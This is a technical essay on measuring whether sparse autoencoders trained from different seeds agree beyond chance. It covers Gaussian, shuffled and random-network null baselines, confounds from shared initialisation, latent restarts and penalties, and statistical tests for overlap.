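The density of an isotropic Gaussian with mean zero depends only on a vector's length, so rotating the data doesn't change their distribution. We can also apply a rotation $R$ to an SAE by replacing the decoder $W_{dec}$ with $RW_{dec}$, the encoder $W_{enc}$ with $W_{enc}R^\top$, and the offset $b_{dec}$ with $Rb_{dec}$. The rotated SAE activates the same latents on $Rx$ as the original does on $x$, with the same reconstruction error. Since $Rx$ and $x$ have the same distribution, an SAE and all its rotated copies have the same expected loss.

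In two dimensions, for example, suppose an SAE has four latents and may use only one at a time, at whatever positive strength fits best. The best dictionary is then a cross with four directions 90 degrees apart. It explains 82% of the variance at any rotation, so two seeds that both find a best dictionary end up with crosses at random angles to each other.

These two crosses agree more than the geometric floor. Every direction in one cross is within 45 degrees of some direction in the other, so every latent passes the 0.7 threshold, and the mean best-match cosine is 0.90. With four independent random directions, 69% of latents would pass and the mean would be 0.72. Training raised the agreement by spacing the directions evenly within each run, although it did not align the two runs with each other.

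In a wide layer this effect is small. Rotation symmetry makes each latent of the second dictionary uniformly distributed relative to any given latent of the first, even if the latents of the second dictionary depend on one another. The probability that at least one of $m$ latents reaches a cosine of $\theta$ is therefore at most $m$ times the probability for a single pair:

$$P\big(\max_j s_{ij}\ge\theta\big)\le m\,\big(1-F_d(\theta)\big).$$

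With 1,024 latents in 128 dimensions, this means that even spacing could raise the median best match from 0.279 to at most about 0.29.

The bound assumes that the two runs use separate data samples, that their starting weights have no preferred direction, and that the optimiser treats all directions alike. Real training often violates at least one of these assumptions. Two runs on the same finite sample can pick up the same sampling noise, and Adam, the usual optimiser, adapts its step size separately for each weight, so it can treat the coordinate axes differently from other directions. Isotropic Gaussian data is therefore useful for testing the pipeline. If SAEs trained on such data agree clearly more than the bound, the cause must be the training procedure or something the runs shared.

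### The same limit in independent component analysis

Independent component analysis (ICA) has a closely related problem with Gaussian data. It assumes that each observed vector has the form $x=As$, where the entries of $s$ are independent sources and the columns of $A$ are the directions to recover. Suppose the sources are Gaussian with variance 1. For any rotation $R$,

$$As=(AR)(R^\top s),$$

and the entries of $R^\top s$ are again independent Gaussians with variance 1. The matrices $A$ and $AR$ therefore produce exactly the same distribution of data, and no sample, however large, can tell them apart. ICA can determine all the directions, up to order and scale, only if at most one source is Gaussian.

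Sparse sources don't have this symmetry. If two independent sources are each active on 10% of the samples, both are active on 1%. After the axes are rotated by 45 degrees, both coordinates are non-zero whenever either source is active, which happens on 19% of the samples. If the rotated coordinates were independent, both would be non-zero on only 3.6%. The original axes can therefore be identified from the data, and two runs of ICA can agree because both have found them.

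### How unequal variances break the symmetry

Giving the Gaussian surrogate the same covariance as the real activations makes no difference to ICA, which usually whitens the data first and so restores the rotation symmetry. An SAE normally trains on unwhitened activations, and its loss measures errors at their original scale, so rotating the dictionary can change the loss.

In the two-dimensional example, suppose the variances along the two axes are 4 and 1 instead of equal. A cross aligned with the axes then explains 88% of the variance, while a diagonal cross explains only 75%. If training finds the best cross from both seeds, the two dictionaries agree perfectly on all four directions, even though the data form a single Gaussian cloud without sparse features.

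For a covariance-matched Gaussian, the symmetry argument covers only the rotations and reflections that leave the covariance matrix unchanged. If all the eigenvalues are different, these are just the reflections that flip the sign of one or more principal components. The argument that seeds should disagree then no longer applies, but different seeds may still end in different local optima. Training on the covariance-matched Gaussian is the most direct way to test whether they do.

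The Gaussian surrogate also removes the extreme tokens that some layers produce, because high-dimensional Gaussian vectors rarely have outlying lengths. One can restore them by whitening the real activations and recording their lengths, then drawing random directions in the whitened space, giving each a randomly chosen recorded length, and undoing the whitening. The resulting vectors have the same covariance as the real ones and a similar share of extreme values, but no preferred directions beyond those the covariance creates. If dictionaries trained on these vectors agree much more than those trained on plain Gaussian data, extreme tokens explain part of the overlap.

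### Clusters in Gaussian data

Agreement above the covariance-matched null may still come from clusters, which SAEs can represent in unhelpful ways. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) studied how GPT-2 completes sentences that name two people, one of them twice. One relevant property, which name comes first, has only two values. SAEs trained on this task tended to learn many more than two latents for such a property, without a clear meaning for each. Makelov and colleagues call this over-splitting and reproduced it in toy models.

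Extra latents are unsurprising, as a mixture of two Gaussian clouds illustrates. A single yes-or-no label identifies a point's cloud but not its position within that cloud, so an SAE with spare latents can lower its loss by using them to encode the position. The shape of round clouds doesn't favor any set of directions, but if the clouds are elongated, SAEs trained from different seeds could agree on latents that describe only the clouds' shape.

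For a stricter surrogate, one can divide the real activations into clusters, estimate the mean and covariance of each, and draw artificial vectors from the resulting mixture. If SAEs trained on the real activations agree no more than SAEs trained on this mixture, the real SAEs may have found only clusters. A covariance matrix in 768 dimensions has 295,296 separate entries, too many to estimate from a small cluster, so small clusters would need a simpler description, such as a few leading components plus equal variance in all other directions.

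### How shuffling can create sparse features

Shuffling seems safer than generating values from a formula because it uses real values. Shuffling coordinates means arranging the activations in a table with one row per token and permuting each column separately. This is easy to do during training. For instance, Gerasimov and colleagues' training loop draws its batches from a store of 262,144 activations, and one could permute its columns each time the store is filled.

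The trouble is that shuffled data can have more sparse structure along the coordinate axes than the original data. Suppose there are only two coordinates and one feature. The feature is active on 10% of the samples and adds 5 to both coordinates:

| Point | Share before shuffling | Share after shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 90% | 81% |
| (5, 0) | 0% | 9% |
| (0, 5) | 0% | 9% |
| (5, 5) | 10% | 1% |

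Before shuffling, every non-zero point lies on the diagonal, and a dictionary needs only that direction. Afterwards, most non-zero points lie on one of the axes. The two axes form a perfect dictionary, with independent coefficients each active on 10% of the samples. Dictionaries trained from different seeds should therefore learn these two directions, although neither was a feature of the original data. A researcher who used this surrogate as a null would observe very high agreement and might wrongly conclude that the agreement on the real data was due to chance.

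Shuffling coordinates always makes them independent, so the shuffled data fits the ICA model exactly, with the coordinate axes as the true directions. ICA can recover these axes if at most one coordinate is Gaussian. Whether an SAE also finds them depends largely on how sparse each coordinate is. A simple check is the excess kurtosis, which measures how heavy a distribution's tails are and is 0 for a Gaussian. It is about 5 for each coordinate in the example. If a coordinate were instead the sum of 100 independent features of this kind with equal weights, its excess kurtosis would be only 0.05, and the shuffled data would look nearly Gaussian. The problem of SAEs finding the coordinate axes is likely to be worst for the outputs of ReLU neurons, which are often exactly zero.

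Coordinate shuffling can also make the null too low, because it destroys correlations between coordinates. In the example, all the variance lies along the diagonal before shuffling, so the effective dimension is 1. Shuffling makes the variance equal in both directions, which raises the effective dimension to 2. In a real layer, this would remove most of the crowding that comes from dominant directions, unless those directions are coordinate axes. Since the two errors go in opposite directions, agreement above or below this null is hard to interpret.

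Shuffling in the principal-component basis avoids the second error. One expresses each activation in coordinates along the principal components, shuffles each coordinate separately across samples, and transforms the result back. The coordinates are already uncorrelated, so shuffling preserves the covariance apart from sampling noise.

This version can still keep real features. In the example, the first principal component is the diagonal and the second has no variance, so shuffling along these components leaves the same mix of points, and the surrogate contains the whole feature. The example is extreme. When thousands of features contribute to hundreds of components, the values along most components will be close to Gaussian, and the shuffled data will resemble the covariance-matched Gaussian. The two surrogates differ mainly along components dominated by one strong feature, a cluster, or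 a few extreme tokens. If the shuffled version produces more agreement than the Gaussian, these components are the place to look for the cause.

### Activations of a random network

A network with random weights gives the most realistic surrogate because its activations come from real text. The most detailed study of such activations is *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, in which Heap and colleagues made three randomised versions of Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The first used the weights that Pythia had before training. The second replaced every weight matrix with Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance as the trained matrix. The third did the same but kept the trained token embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input.

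The control kept the trained network but replaced its input with Gaussian noise, using a new random vector for each occurrence of a token.

For every version, they trained TopK SAEs with 32 active latents on 100 million tokens. A language model then wrote an explanation for each of 100 latents per SAE and used it to judge whether the latent really fired on highlighted tokens. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the control's scores were close to chance. But the random networks' latents tended to fire on only one or a few different tokens, even in later layers, where the trained network's latents fired on a more varied set.

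A random network may also add sparse structure to the data. In a toy experiment, Heap and colleagues compared artificial data made from sparse features with Gaussian data of the same mean and standard deviation. SAEs needed much less activity to explain the sparse data equally well. After both datasets had passed through a small random network, the difference was much smaller, and the outputs looked fairly sparse for either input. One likely reason is that a feedforward layer outputs a weighted sum of fixed vectors, one per neuron, and with random weights and a ReLU, each neuron is inactive about half the time. These vectors form a kind of dictionary, which two SAE seeds could both find. Randomizing the network therefore removes what the model learned in training, but the resulting data may still contain features.

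The control with Gaussian inputs differs from a Gaussian surrogate for the activations because the noise passes through the trained layers before it reaches the SAE, and those layers can give it structure. Heap and colleagues expected the activations to become less Gaussian and easier to reconstruct in later layers. Their control doesn't clearly support this, since its reconstruction errors tended to grow from layer to layer.

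They scored explanations and reconstruction, not agreement between dictionaries. Gerasimov and colleagues measured agreement in a control experiment with a randomly initialised GPT-2. Over a wide range of cosine thresholds, the stable fraction collapsed and most latents were unstable, whereas SAEs on the trained GPT-2 kept a large stable fraction. Training on text with a shared recipe and data order was therefore not enough to produce the agreement seen on the trained model.

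The experiment doesn't rule out covariance as the explanation. Training changes both the features and the covariance of a network's activations, so the two networks may differ in both. A random GPT-2 with weights of the same scale as the trained ones would be a somewhat closer control. Heap and colleagues found that SAEs on networks with rescaled random weights resembled those on the trained network more than SAEs on untrained networks did, and they suspect that weight size is the reason. But this control still wouldn't reproduce the trained covariance, so it can't replace the Gaussian surrogate.

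### What is known about SAEs on Gaussian data

No published study appears to have measured how much SAEs from different seeds agree when they are trained on Gaussian or shuffled activations. We therefore don't know how much agreement covariance alone would produce in trained SAEs, including for the well-known results on Llama and GPT-2.

The closest evidence comes from *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, which matched latents from SAEs trained on real activations with latents from SAEs trained on covariance-matched Gaussian data. It ablated each latent and its match separately, and compared the two changes in the vision model's output. A pair passed if the difference between the changes was at most half as large as the change from ablating the first latent. Between SAEs trained on real activations, 41% of 2,560 pairs passed in the SigLIP layer and 70% in the DINOv2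 layer. Between real and Gaussian SAEs, no pair passed in SigLIP and one of 2,560 passed in DINOv2.

This is good evidence that covariance alone doesn't produce latents with the same effect on the network. It is weaker evidence about directions, because a pair with nearly parallel decoder vectors can still fail the comparison if the two latents fire on different inputs. The comparison also doesn't measure how much the Gaussian SAEs agree with one another.

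Decoder cosines are worth computing both among surrogate SAEs and between real and surrogate SAEs. The agreement among surrogate SAEs gives the null for the overall shared fraction. Matching real SAEs with surrogate SAEs can help explain individual latents. If a latent recurs across real seeds and has a close counterpart in SAEs trained on Gaussian data, the covariance is enough to explain its direction. If a recurring latent has no such counterpart, its direction depends on something the Gaussian data lack. This second comparison would be useful even if the surrogate SAEs agreed almost perfectly with each other, because they could agree on different directions from the real ones.

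## Agreement produced by the training procedure

A fitted null includes all the agreement that training adds, but doesn't separate its causes. If dictionaries trained on Gaussian data agree, the cause may be the covariance, shared starting weights, a rule for restarting dead latents or a penalty in the loss. Identifying the cause is useful because researchers can change or switch off most of these. Training can also hide agreement, especially when a run stops too early.

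### Shared starting weights

Suppose two SAEs start from the same decoder vectors but train on different activations, for example from neighbouring layers. Let $c_1$ and $c_2$ be the cosines between a latent's starting vector and its final vector in each run. If the two runs push the vector in unrelated directions, the changes are nearly perpendicular to each other in a wide layer, and the cosine between the final vectors is about $c_1c_2$. With $c_1=c_2=0.9$, that cosine is about 0.81. The latents still pass the usual threshold of 0.7 if training turns each vector by about 33 degrees, which leaves it with a cosine of about 0.84 to its start.

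This is why Paulo and Belrose are wary of the matches that Balagansky and colleagues (2024) found between adjacent layers of Gemma 2, using Gemma Scope SAEs that all started from the same seed. Some of the matches are probably genuine, since each layer only adds to a running sum and neighbouring layers carry much of the same information, but we can't tell how many from decoder cosines alone.

A quick test for the influence of a common start is to compare the indices of matched latents. If the two SAEs start independently, a latent's match has the same index in the other SAE with probability $1/m$. If many matched pairs have identical indices, the common start has influenced the pairing. The proper control is to retrain one of the SAEs with a new seed. If that takes too much compute, one can save the starting weights, compute $c_1c_2$ for every latent and check how far the observed cosine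 exceeds it.

### Dictionaries that barely leave their start

How much agreement a shared seed produces depends on how far training moves the vectors. Korznikov and colleagues tracked the training of a JumpReLU SAE, a variant that learns a firing threshold for each latent. After 5% of training, it explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, and most decoder vectors were still close to their starting values. After 10%, it explained 82%, and many vectors still had a cosine of around 0.8 with their starting values. If two runs with the same seed stopped there, such vectors would have a cosine of about 0.64 with their counterparts from the shared start alone. The reported cosines cover only early training, so the vectors may have moved much further by the end.

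The observation led to two controls. A frozen decoder keeps its random starting vectors while the rest of the SAE trains. In a soft-frozen decoder, the vectors can move, but after each step the training code pulls back any vector whose cosine similarity to its starting vector has fallen below a limit, usually 0.8. The table gives the scores for BatchTopK SAEs with about 160 active latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Probing is the accuracy of a classifier that uses a single latent (guessing scores 0.5), and causal editing measures whether changing latents alters one fact about a subject without altering others. The last column applies the $c_1c_2$ rule to vectors at the limit of their allowed range.

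| Decoder | Variance explained | Probing | Causal editing | Cosine from a shared seed alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 | unknown |
| Soft-frozen, limit 0.80 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 | about 0.64 |
| Soft-frozen, limit 0.90 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 | about 0.81 |
| Soft-frozen, limit 0.95 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 | about 0.90 |
| Frozen, drawn with the data's covariance | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 | 1 |
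| Frozen, uniformly random | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 | 1 |

Across several layers and models, fully trained SAEs were significantly better than Korznikov and colleagues' controls in 41 of 60 comparisons on probing and causal editing, so their claim that the controls match trained SAEs is a little too strong. But the gaps are often small, and an SAE can clearly score well on these tests without its decoder vectors moving far from their initial values. Two SAEs with frozen decoders and the same seed would have identical dictionaries, and both could probe nearly as well as a trained SAE, although neither had learned any of its directions. Freezing the encoder instead would similarly raise agreement scores based on activations, because two SAEs with the same random encoder activate on much the same inputs.

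All the SAEs in this study shared their starting weights and data order. This is sensible for comparing scores between methods but makes the dictionaries unsuitable for measuring overlap. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* avoided the problem by giving its ordinary SAEs seeds 1 to 5 and its random-decoder SAEs seeds 11 to 15.

Frozen decoders with uniformly random directions agree across seeds only at the geometric floor, which is about 0.09 for the 73,728 latents and 2,304 dimensions in the Gemma experiment. Frozen decoders drawn with the data's covariance agree more, because their vectors concentrate along the same dominant directions. Soft-frozen decoders can also exceed the floor, even from uniformly random starts. Korznikov and colleagues calculate a probability below $10^{-315}$ that any vector can reach an arbitrary true direction, but a vector can still move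 part of the way. The nearest starting vector is typically about 85 degrees from a given true direction. Turning it 37 degrees towards that direction, the most that the limit of 0.8 allows, leaves it 48 degrees away, at a cosine of 0.67. Two runs that do this from unrelated starts agree at about $0.67^2=0.45$, far above the floor but well short of 0.7. Moderate cosines between independent seeds may therefore come from a common target that neither run has reached.

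### Common data and starting vectors taken from data

Paulo and Belrose changed only the starting weights between runs, and their SAEs saw exactly the same data in the same order. This isolates the effect of the start, but the runs still have a lot in common. Any accidental pattern in the sample affects both, and so does the order of the batches, for instance by determining which inputs each SAE meets while its vectors are still moving quickly. Comparing one reference SAE with several others can separate these influences:

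| Starting weights | Activations | What can raise agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Same, in the same order | Everything (differences come only from numerical noise) |
| Same | New sample | Start, recipe, distribution of the data |
| New | Same, in the same order | Order, accidents of the sample, recipe, distribution |
| New | Same, in a new order | Accidents of the sample, recipe, distribution |
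| New | New sample | Recipe, distribution |

The last row is the fairest test of whether a feature belongs to the distribution of activations. If agreement drops sharply between the third row and the last, part of the usual cross-seed agreement came from shared data.

Changing the seed doesn't always change the initialization. Tristan Hume mentioned in a forum comment that Anthropic's early dictionary learning used "a kind-of-PCA-like algorithm on the activations" to choose starting vectors. PCA doesn't depend on the seed, so two runs that start this way may agree almost perfectly before the first training step.

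Picking individual activations as starting vectors causes a milder version of the problem. If each run draws 16,384 vectors at random from the same store of 262,144, on average one in sixteen of the first run's starting vectors, or about 1,000, also appears in the second run. The other starting vectors still follow the covariance of the data. The remedy is to draw each run's starting vectors from a separate sample and to report agreement at step zero, scored exactly as at the end. A rise in agreement from 0.4 to 0.5 is much weaker evidence that an SAE has learned something than a rise to 0.5 from the chance floor.

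Gerasimov and colleagues initialized new SAEs from the latents of earlier ones. They pooled the decoder vectors of several runs, removed near-duplicates, and kept the 16,384 that recurred most often across seeds. After brief tuning, the new SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one, whereas an SAE built from the least recurrent vectors did much worse. This is a reasonable way to build a more reproducible dictionary, but two SAEs built from the same pool would agree mainly because they started from the same vectors. A test of agreement would therefore need two pools from separate sets of runs. Tuning also moved some latents towards directions that recur less often, which suggests that these directions help with reconstruction.

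### Restarting dead latents

Bricken and colleagues restart dead latents at badly reconstructed inputs, which reintroduces data-derived vectors midway through training. If two runs reconstruct the same inputs badly early on, as may happen with activation vectors that have unusually large norms, agreement between their dictionaries jumps.

Liu observed such a jump in a small transformer with 128 dimensions, trained on arithmetic modulo 113. With restarts, the mean best-match cosine reached 0.888 at epoch 10 (an epoch is one pass through the data). Anyone who stopped there could have reported an almost fully reproducible dictionary, but the mean later fell below what Liu calls the unregularized baseline. Liu's null for this layer is about 0.30. If every latent either matched perfectly or stayed at the null, 84% would have to match perfectly to give a mean of 0.888.

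Some of these matches may reflect real features. When restarting latents from badly reconstructed inputs came up in a forum discussion, Pierre Peigne suspected that such inputs contain rare features the dictionary still lacks. Two runs that pick the same inputs might then learn the same features. Those matches should survive further training, but in Liu's experiment the overall agreement did not. Peigne preferred to extract features from batches of such inputs instead of copying the worst ones directly.

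The simplest control is to train a pair of SAEs without restarts. If too many latents then die, one can draw each run's replacements from separate data, stop the restarts early and continue training for a long time. Logging which latents restarted, and when, also makes it possible to score them separately and check whether they still point at the inputs they came from.

### Training length

Stopping early usually has the opposite effect. In Liu's small transformer, reconstruction loss stopped improving by epoch 20, when agreement between TopK SAEs was still indistinguishable from that of random dictionaries. Agreement then rose for more than 1,000 epochs and levelled off at 0.73, which is 2.44 times the random value. The soft-frozen decoders suggest that the loss is a poor guide to agreement because an encoder with tens of thousands of directions can find combinations that reconstruct well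 long before any single direction has settled.

Liu found the same delay in three Pythia language models. In layer 21 of the largest, Pythia-410M, agreement reached 4.3–4.7 times the random value for dictionaries of very different sizes after enough training. SAEs had seemed unstable above a certain dictionary size, but this limit disappeared with more training.

The two multiples aren't directly comparable, because a lower random baseline allows a higher maximum multiple. Perfect agreement would be 3.3 times random in the small transformer. In the 1,024 dimensions of Pythia-410M, with between 1,000 and 10,000 latents, the random baseline is about 0.10–0.12, so perfect agreement would be roughly 8 to 10 times random. A multiple of 4.3–4.7 there means a cosine of about 0.43–0.56, lower than the 0.73 in the small transformer.

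In a companion study, *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders*, the agreement within 1.5% of the floor came from short runs on stored activations. Longer training raised it, but agreement between activations and between the latents' effects lagged behind. So the decoder vectors may start to match well before the latents do the same job. (The conference site also lists the study as *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility*, with the same abstract, so the two listings are one piece of evidence.)

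The amount of data has a similar effect. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million activations and matched each with a reference trained on 500 million. They used Paulo and Belrose's strict rule, under which the encoder and decoder matchings must agree and both cosines must reach 0.7:

| Model | SAE | 5M | 25M | 50M |
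|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 2.2% | 16.9% | 28.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | ReLU | 28.4% | 41.1% | 47.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | BatchTopK | 1.1% | 8.8% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | ReLU | 18.6% | 25.2% | 29.5% |
| Pythia-160M | BatchTopK | 1.7% | 8.4% | 14.9% |
| Pythia-160M | ReLU | 23.5% | 29.1% | 32.2% |

Reconstruction needed far less data than agreement did. The Gemma BatchTopK SAEs trained on 5 million activations scored on average only 0.007 below the reference, on a scale where 1 means that the reconstructions fully preserve the model's predictions. Their dictionaries were also somewhat related to the reference dictionary. In the BatchTopK configuration with 2.2% strict matches, the mean decoder cosine was 0.454, and the two matchings chose the same partner for 67% of the latents.

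Part of that similarity may come from shared initial weights. Ghosh and colleagues print three example pairs, and in two of them the latent has the same index in both SAEs (2782 and 1507). If the SAEs, with 16,384 latents each, had been initialized independently, the chance of at least two such matches in three pairs would be about one in 90 million, so they very probably began with the same weights. The pair with index 2782 has a mean alignment below 0.2, and its latent is described as the word "average" in one SAE and as mathematical formatting in the other. Similarity left over from initialization could be enough to pair latents that now represent different things.

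Similarity left over from the shared initialisation can't explain the increase from 2% to 29%, because an SAE trained on more data should have moved further from its starting weights. But a shared initialisation can also lead both runs into the same local optimum, so SAEs with different seeds might agree less than these percentages suggest. It's also unclear how much of the increase comes from more data rather than more updates. The paper says that the number of optimisation steps was fixed, yet also that training used each selected activation only once. With batches of 2,048, using each activation once would take about 2,400 steps for 5 million activations and 244,000 for the reference.

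Ghosh and colleagues also prove that, under two assumptions, an SAE trained on a fixed fraction of the data and one trained on all of it converge to the same dictionary as the sample grows. The assumptions are that training approaches the best possible loss and that all the best solutions have the same directions up to order. The theorem does not assume sparse features. Like the theorem of Ben-David and colleagues on clustering, it depends on whether the objective has a unique optimum, which Gaussian data with distinct variances might also provide.

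Paulo and Belrose found that overlap increases with training time, but longer training could also raise agreement on featureless data, particularly if both runs pass over the same sample hundreds of times. One should save checkpoints of the SAEs trained on real and surrogate data at the same steps and compare the two overlap curves. If only the real curve rises, training is recovering structure that the surrogate lacks. If both rise together, much of the increase could come from covariance and the training recipe.

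### Penalties and anchors

Some changes to the training procedure aim to make SAEs more reproducible. They often work, but they change how agreement should be interpreted. If many dictionaries reconstruct the data equally well and a penalty always favours the same one, every run will find that one, even if it is no closer to the truth than the others.

Jedryszek and Crook add an L2 penalty, the sum of the SAE's squared weights. They suspect that much of its benefit comes from killing most of the latents, which leaves a dictionary of a suitable size. If so, an ordinary SAE with 1,500 latents might learn similar features. That control is missing, and it is especially needed because Paulo and Belrose found that smaller dictionaries overlap more anyway.

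Better steering would be independent evidence that the surviving latents are meaningful. Jedryszek and Crook added latents' decoder vectors to the model's activations and had another language model judge whether the text changed as expected. The success rate was 13.0% with the penalty and 6.3% without. However, they tested only latents with a valid explanation. All 300 sampled without the penalty had one, but only 185 of the 300 sampled with it did. Counting the other 115 as failures would reduce the 13.0% to 8.0%.

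An L1 penalty, which sums the absolute values of the weights, can produce agreement between SAEs by pulling their latents towards the coordinate axes, which are the same for every seed. The sum is 1 for a unit vector along an axis but 28 for one spread evenly over the 784 pixels of an MNIST image. L2 doesn't carry this risk because rotating a vector leaves its sum of squares unchanged, so L2 has no preferred directions. On MNIST, L1 raised the strict share from 1.7% to 14.1%. To test whether the axes caused this, one could apply a random rotation to the activations for one of the two SAEs, train it, rotate its decoder back and compare again. The same test would detect any preference for the axes that comes from the Adam optimiser.

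Agreement also depends on how the weights are initialized and constrained. With untied starting weights and no weight penalty, 3.6% of latents in the MNIST SAEs had a match above 0.7. This rose to 48% when Jedryszek and Crook gave each latent's encoder and decoder the same starting vector and constrained the decoder's length during training. The seeds still differed, so the runs shared no starting vectors. A baseline computed for one training setup may therefore be badly wrong for another.

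Other methods constrain the latents within each dictionary. *Beyond SAEs* penalises similarity between latents that fire together. Wang and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Gerasimov and colleagues, order the latents and require increasingly long initial segments of the list to reconstruct the activation. Neither rule refers to another run, so neither directly builds in agreement. But an ordering can make the learned dictionary depend much more on the covariance of the activations. If a linear autoencoder with perpendicular directions has to reconstruct as well as possible with its first direction, its first two, and so on, the solution is exactly PCA, which finds the same directions in Gaussian data with the same covariance. The surrogate SAEs must therefore use the same rule as the real ones.

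Joint training builds agreement into the objective. Mutual Feature Regularization (Marks et al., 2024) trains several SAEs in parallel and encourages them to learn similar features, so their overlap shows only that the method works as intended. A fair comparison would train two groups separately and match SAEs only across groups. Distilled Matryoshka SAEs (Martin-Linares and Ling, 2025) build in agreement between successive training cycles. After each cycle, the method selects the latents that contribute most to the model's predictions and freezes their encoder directions for the next. Of about 65,000 latents, 197 persist through these cycles, and Jedryszek and Crook cite them as support for a compact core of features. Each of these latents had to be selected again in every cycle, but training didn't have to rediscover it because its encoder direction was frozen.

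Archetypal SAEs (Fel et al., 2025) tie decoder vectors to reference points derived from the data. They are named after archetypal analysis, an older method in which each component is a weighted average of data points. Averaging can produce high agreement on its own. Suppose the activations have a mean of length 1, and each one deviates from it in a random direction by a length of 3. Two such activations have a typical cosine of $1/(1+9)=0.1$. The average of 50 of them deviates from the mean by a squared length of only $9/50=0.18$, so two averages over separate random sets have a cosine of $1/1.18=0.85$, and every pair would pass the 0.7 threshold before any training.

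Subtracting the mean first removes this effect, but averages of a limited set of reference points still lie in the region those points occupy. The matching null is a dictionary of random weighted averages of the same points, with weights about as concentrated as in the trained SAE. Each run should also draw its reference points from its own sample of the data. Otherwise, both dictionaries are made of averages of the same points, and a new seed changes only the weights.

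## Testing whether an observed overlap exceeds chance

Suppose two SAEs agree at a mean cosine of 0.73 and the null baseline is 0.30. A paper could report the excess as a difference of 0.43, as 2.4 times chance, or as 61% of the distance from chance to perfect agreement. All three are correct, but they can rank the same dictionaries differently.

### Difference, ratio and corrected score

The 61% is the corrected score:

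$$S_{\text{corr}}=\frac{S_{\text{obs}}-S_{\text{null}}}{1-S_{\text{null}}}.$$

It is 0 at chance, 1 for identical dictionaries and negative below chance. Cohen's kappa, which measures how much two human raters agree beyond chance, has the same form.

The example comes from Liu's small transformer. Liu's result for Pythia-410M, taken as 4.5 times a null of 0.11, gives this comparison:

| | Small transformer | Pythia-410M |
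|---|---|---|
| Dimensions | 128 | 1,024 |
| Null baseline | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| Observed mean cosine | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Difference | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Ratio | 2.44 | 4.5 |
| Corrected score | 0.61 | 0.43 |

The ratio makes the Pythia dictionaries look almost twice as reproducible, although their latents match less closely. A wider layer has a lower null and therefore a higher ratio, even if the observed cosines stay the same. Ratios are even less useful for shared fractions. Random latents almost never exceed a cosine of 0.7 in a wide layer, so a single match among thousands would give a very large ratio.

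The corrected score is easier to interpret because it equals the share $p$ of latents that match perfectly when the rest score at the null level. In that case the observed mean is $p+(1-p)S_{\text{null}}$, and solving for $p$ gives the corrected score. Real dictionaries also contain intermediate matches, so a corrected score of 0.61 doesn't necessarily mean that 61% of latents match perfectly. A histogram of the cosines shows the actual share of perfect matches.

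When the null is high, small errors in it can change the corrected score substantially. An observed score of 0.92 gives a corrected score of 0.20 if the null is 0.90, but only 0.11 if it is 0.91. In the eight-dimensional toy experiment of Song and colleagues, the standard SAE scored 0.63 against a null between 0.60 and 0.68, so its corrected score could be anywhere from 0.08 to −0.16. Over the same range of nulls, the TopK SAE's score of 0.97 is corrected to 0.91–0.93. Papers should report the observed score and the null alongside any corrected score, and say which null they used, because a corrected score of 0.4 means much less against random directions than against SAEs trained on surrogate data.

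### A threshold from the surrogate runs

Counting matched latents requires a threshold, which researchers can set using surrogate runs. They can match the surrogate SAEs with each other, record the cosine between each latent and its match, and use the value that only 1% of these cosines exceed. This threshold has a false-match rate of 1%, and because it depends only on surrogate data, nobody can tune it to inflate the real result. Researchers who prefer to keep a threshold of 0.7 for comparison with other papers can instead report how many surrogate latents pass it.

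In a hypothetical study, 42% of latents match between real runs and 5% match between surrogate runs. If chance matches are equally common in both, they account for 5 of every 42 matches between real runs, or about one in eight.

That estimate is slightly pessimistic, because a latent with a genuine counterpart doesn't need a chance match to pass. Let $g$ be the share of latents with genuine counterparts, and suppose they all pass. Then $0.42=g+0.05(1-g)$, so $g=0.39$, which is the corrected score for the shared fraction. The remaining 3 percentage points are chance matches, about one in fourteen of the observed matches.

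The chance matches are unlikely to be spread evenly, so it helps to divide the matches by cosine. The figures below continue the hypothetical study:

| Cosine with match | Real latents | Surrogate latents | Share of real matches the null could explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70–0.80 | 10% | 4.0% | 40% |
| 0.80–0.90 | 12% | 0.9% | 8% |
| Above 0.90 | 20% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| All matches | 42% | 5.0% | 12% |

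Someone who wants to study individual latents could safely start with the matches in the third row. In the first row, two in five matches might be due to chance, and the surrogate can't be used to tell which ones.

All of this assumes that the surrogate's false-match rate applies to the real runs. If a study trains two surrogate sets because a single set can't match both the sparsity and the reconstruction error of the real SAEs, it should report the higher of the two false-match rates.

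### Nine seeds, 36 pairs

Nine SAEs form $9\times8/2=36$ pairs, but the 36 scores are not independent. Each SAE is in eight pairs, so one unusual SAE affects eight scores. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* treats the pairwise scores as dependent for this reason.

Suppose eight of the runs agree with each other at 0.70, and the ninth agrees with each of them at 0.50. The mean over all pairs is 0.656. Dividing the standard deviation of the 36 scores by $\sqrt{36}$ gives a standard error of 0.014, which is far too small.

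The jackknife resamples whole runs instead. It leaves out one run at a time and recomputes the mean from the 28 pairs that remain. Without the ninth run the mean is 0.70, and without any other run it is 0.65. If $\theta_{(i)}$ is the mean without run $i$ and $\bar\theta$ the average of these nine values, the standard error is

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{n-1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\theta_{(i)}-\bar\theta\big)^2}=0.044,$$

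about three times the naive figure. A bootstrap, which draws nine runs with replacement, also works, but it has to discard pairs in which a run meets its own copy, since their cosine is exactly 1. Having thousands of latents per dictionary doesn't solve the problem, because an unusual run can shift many of them together.

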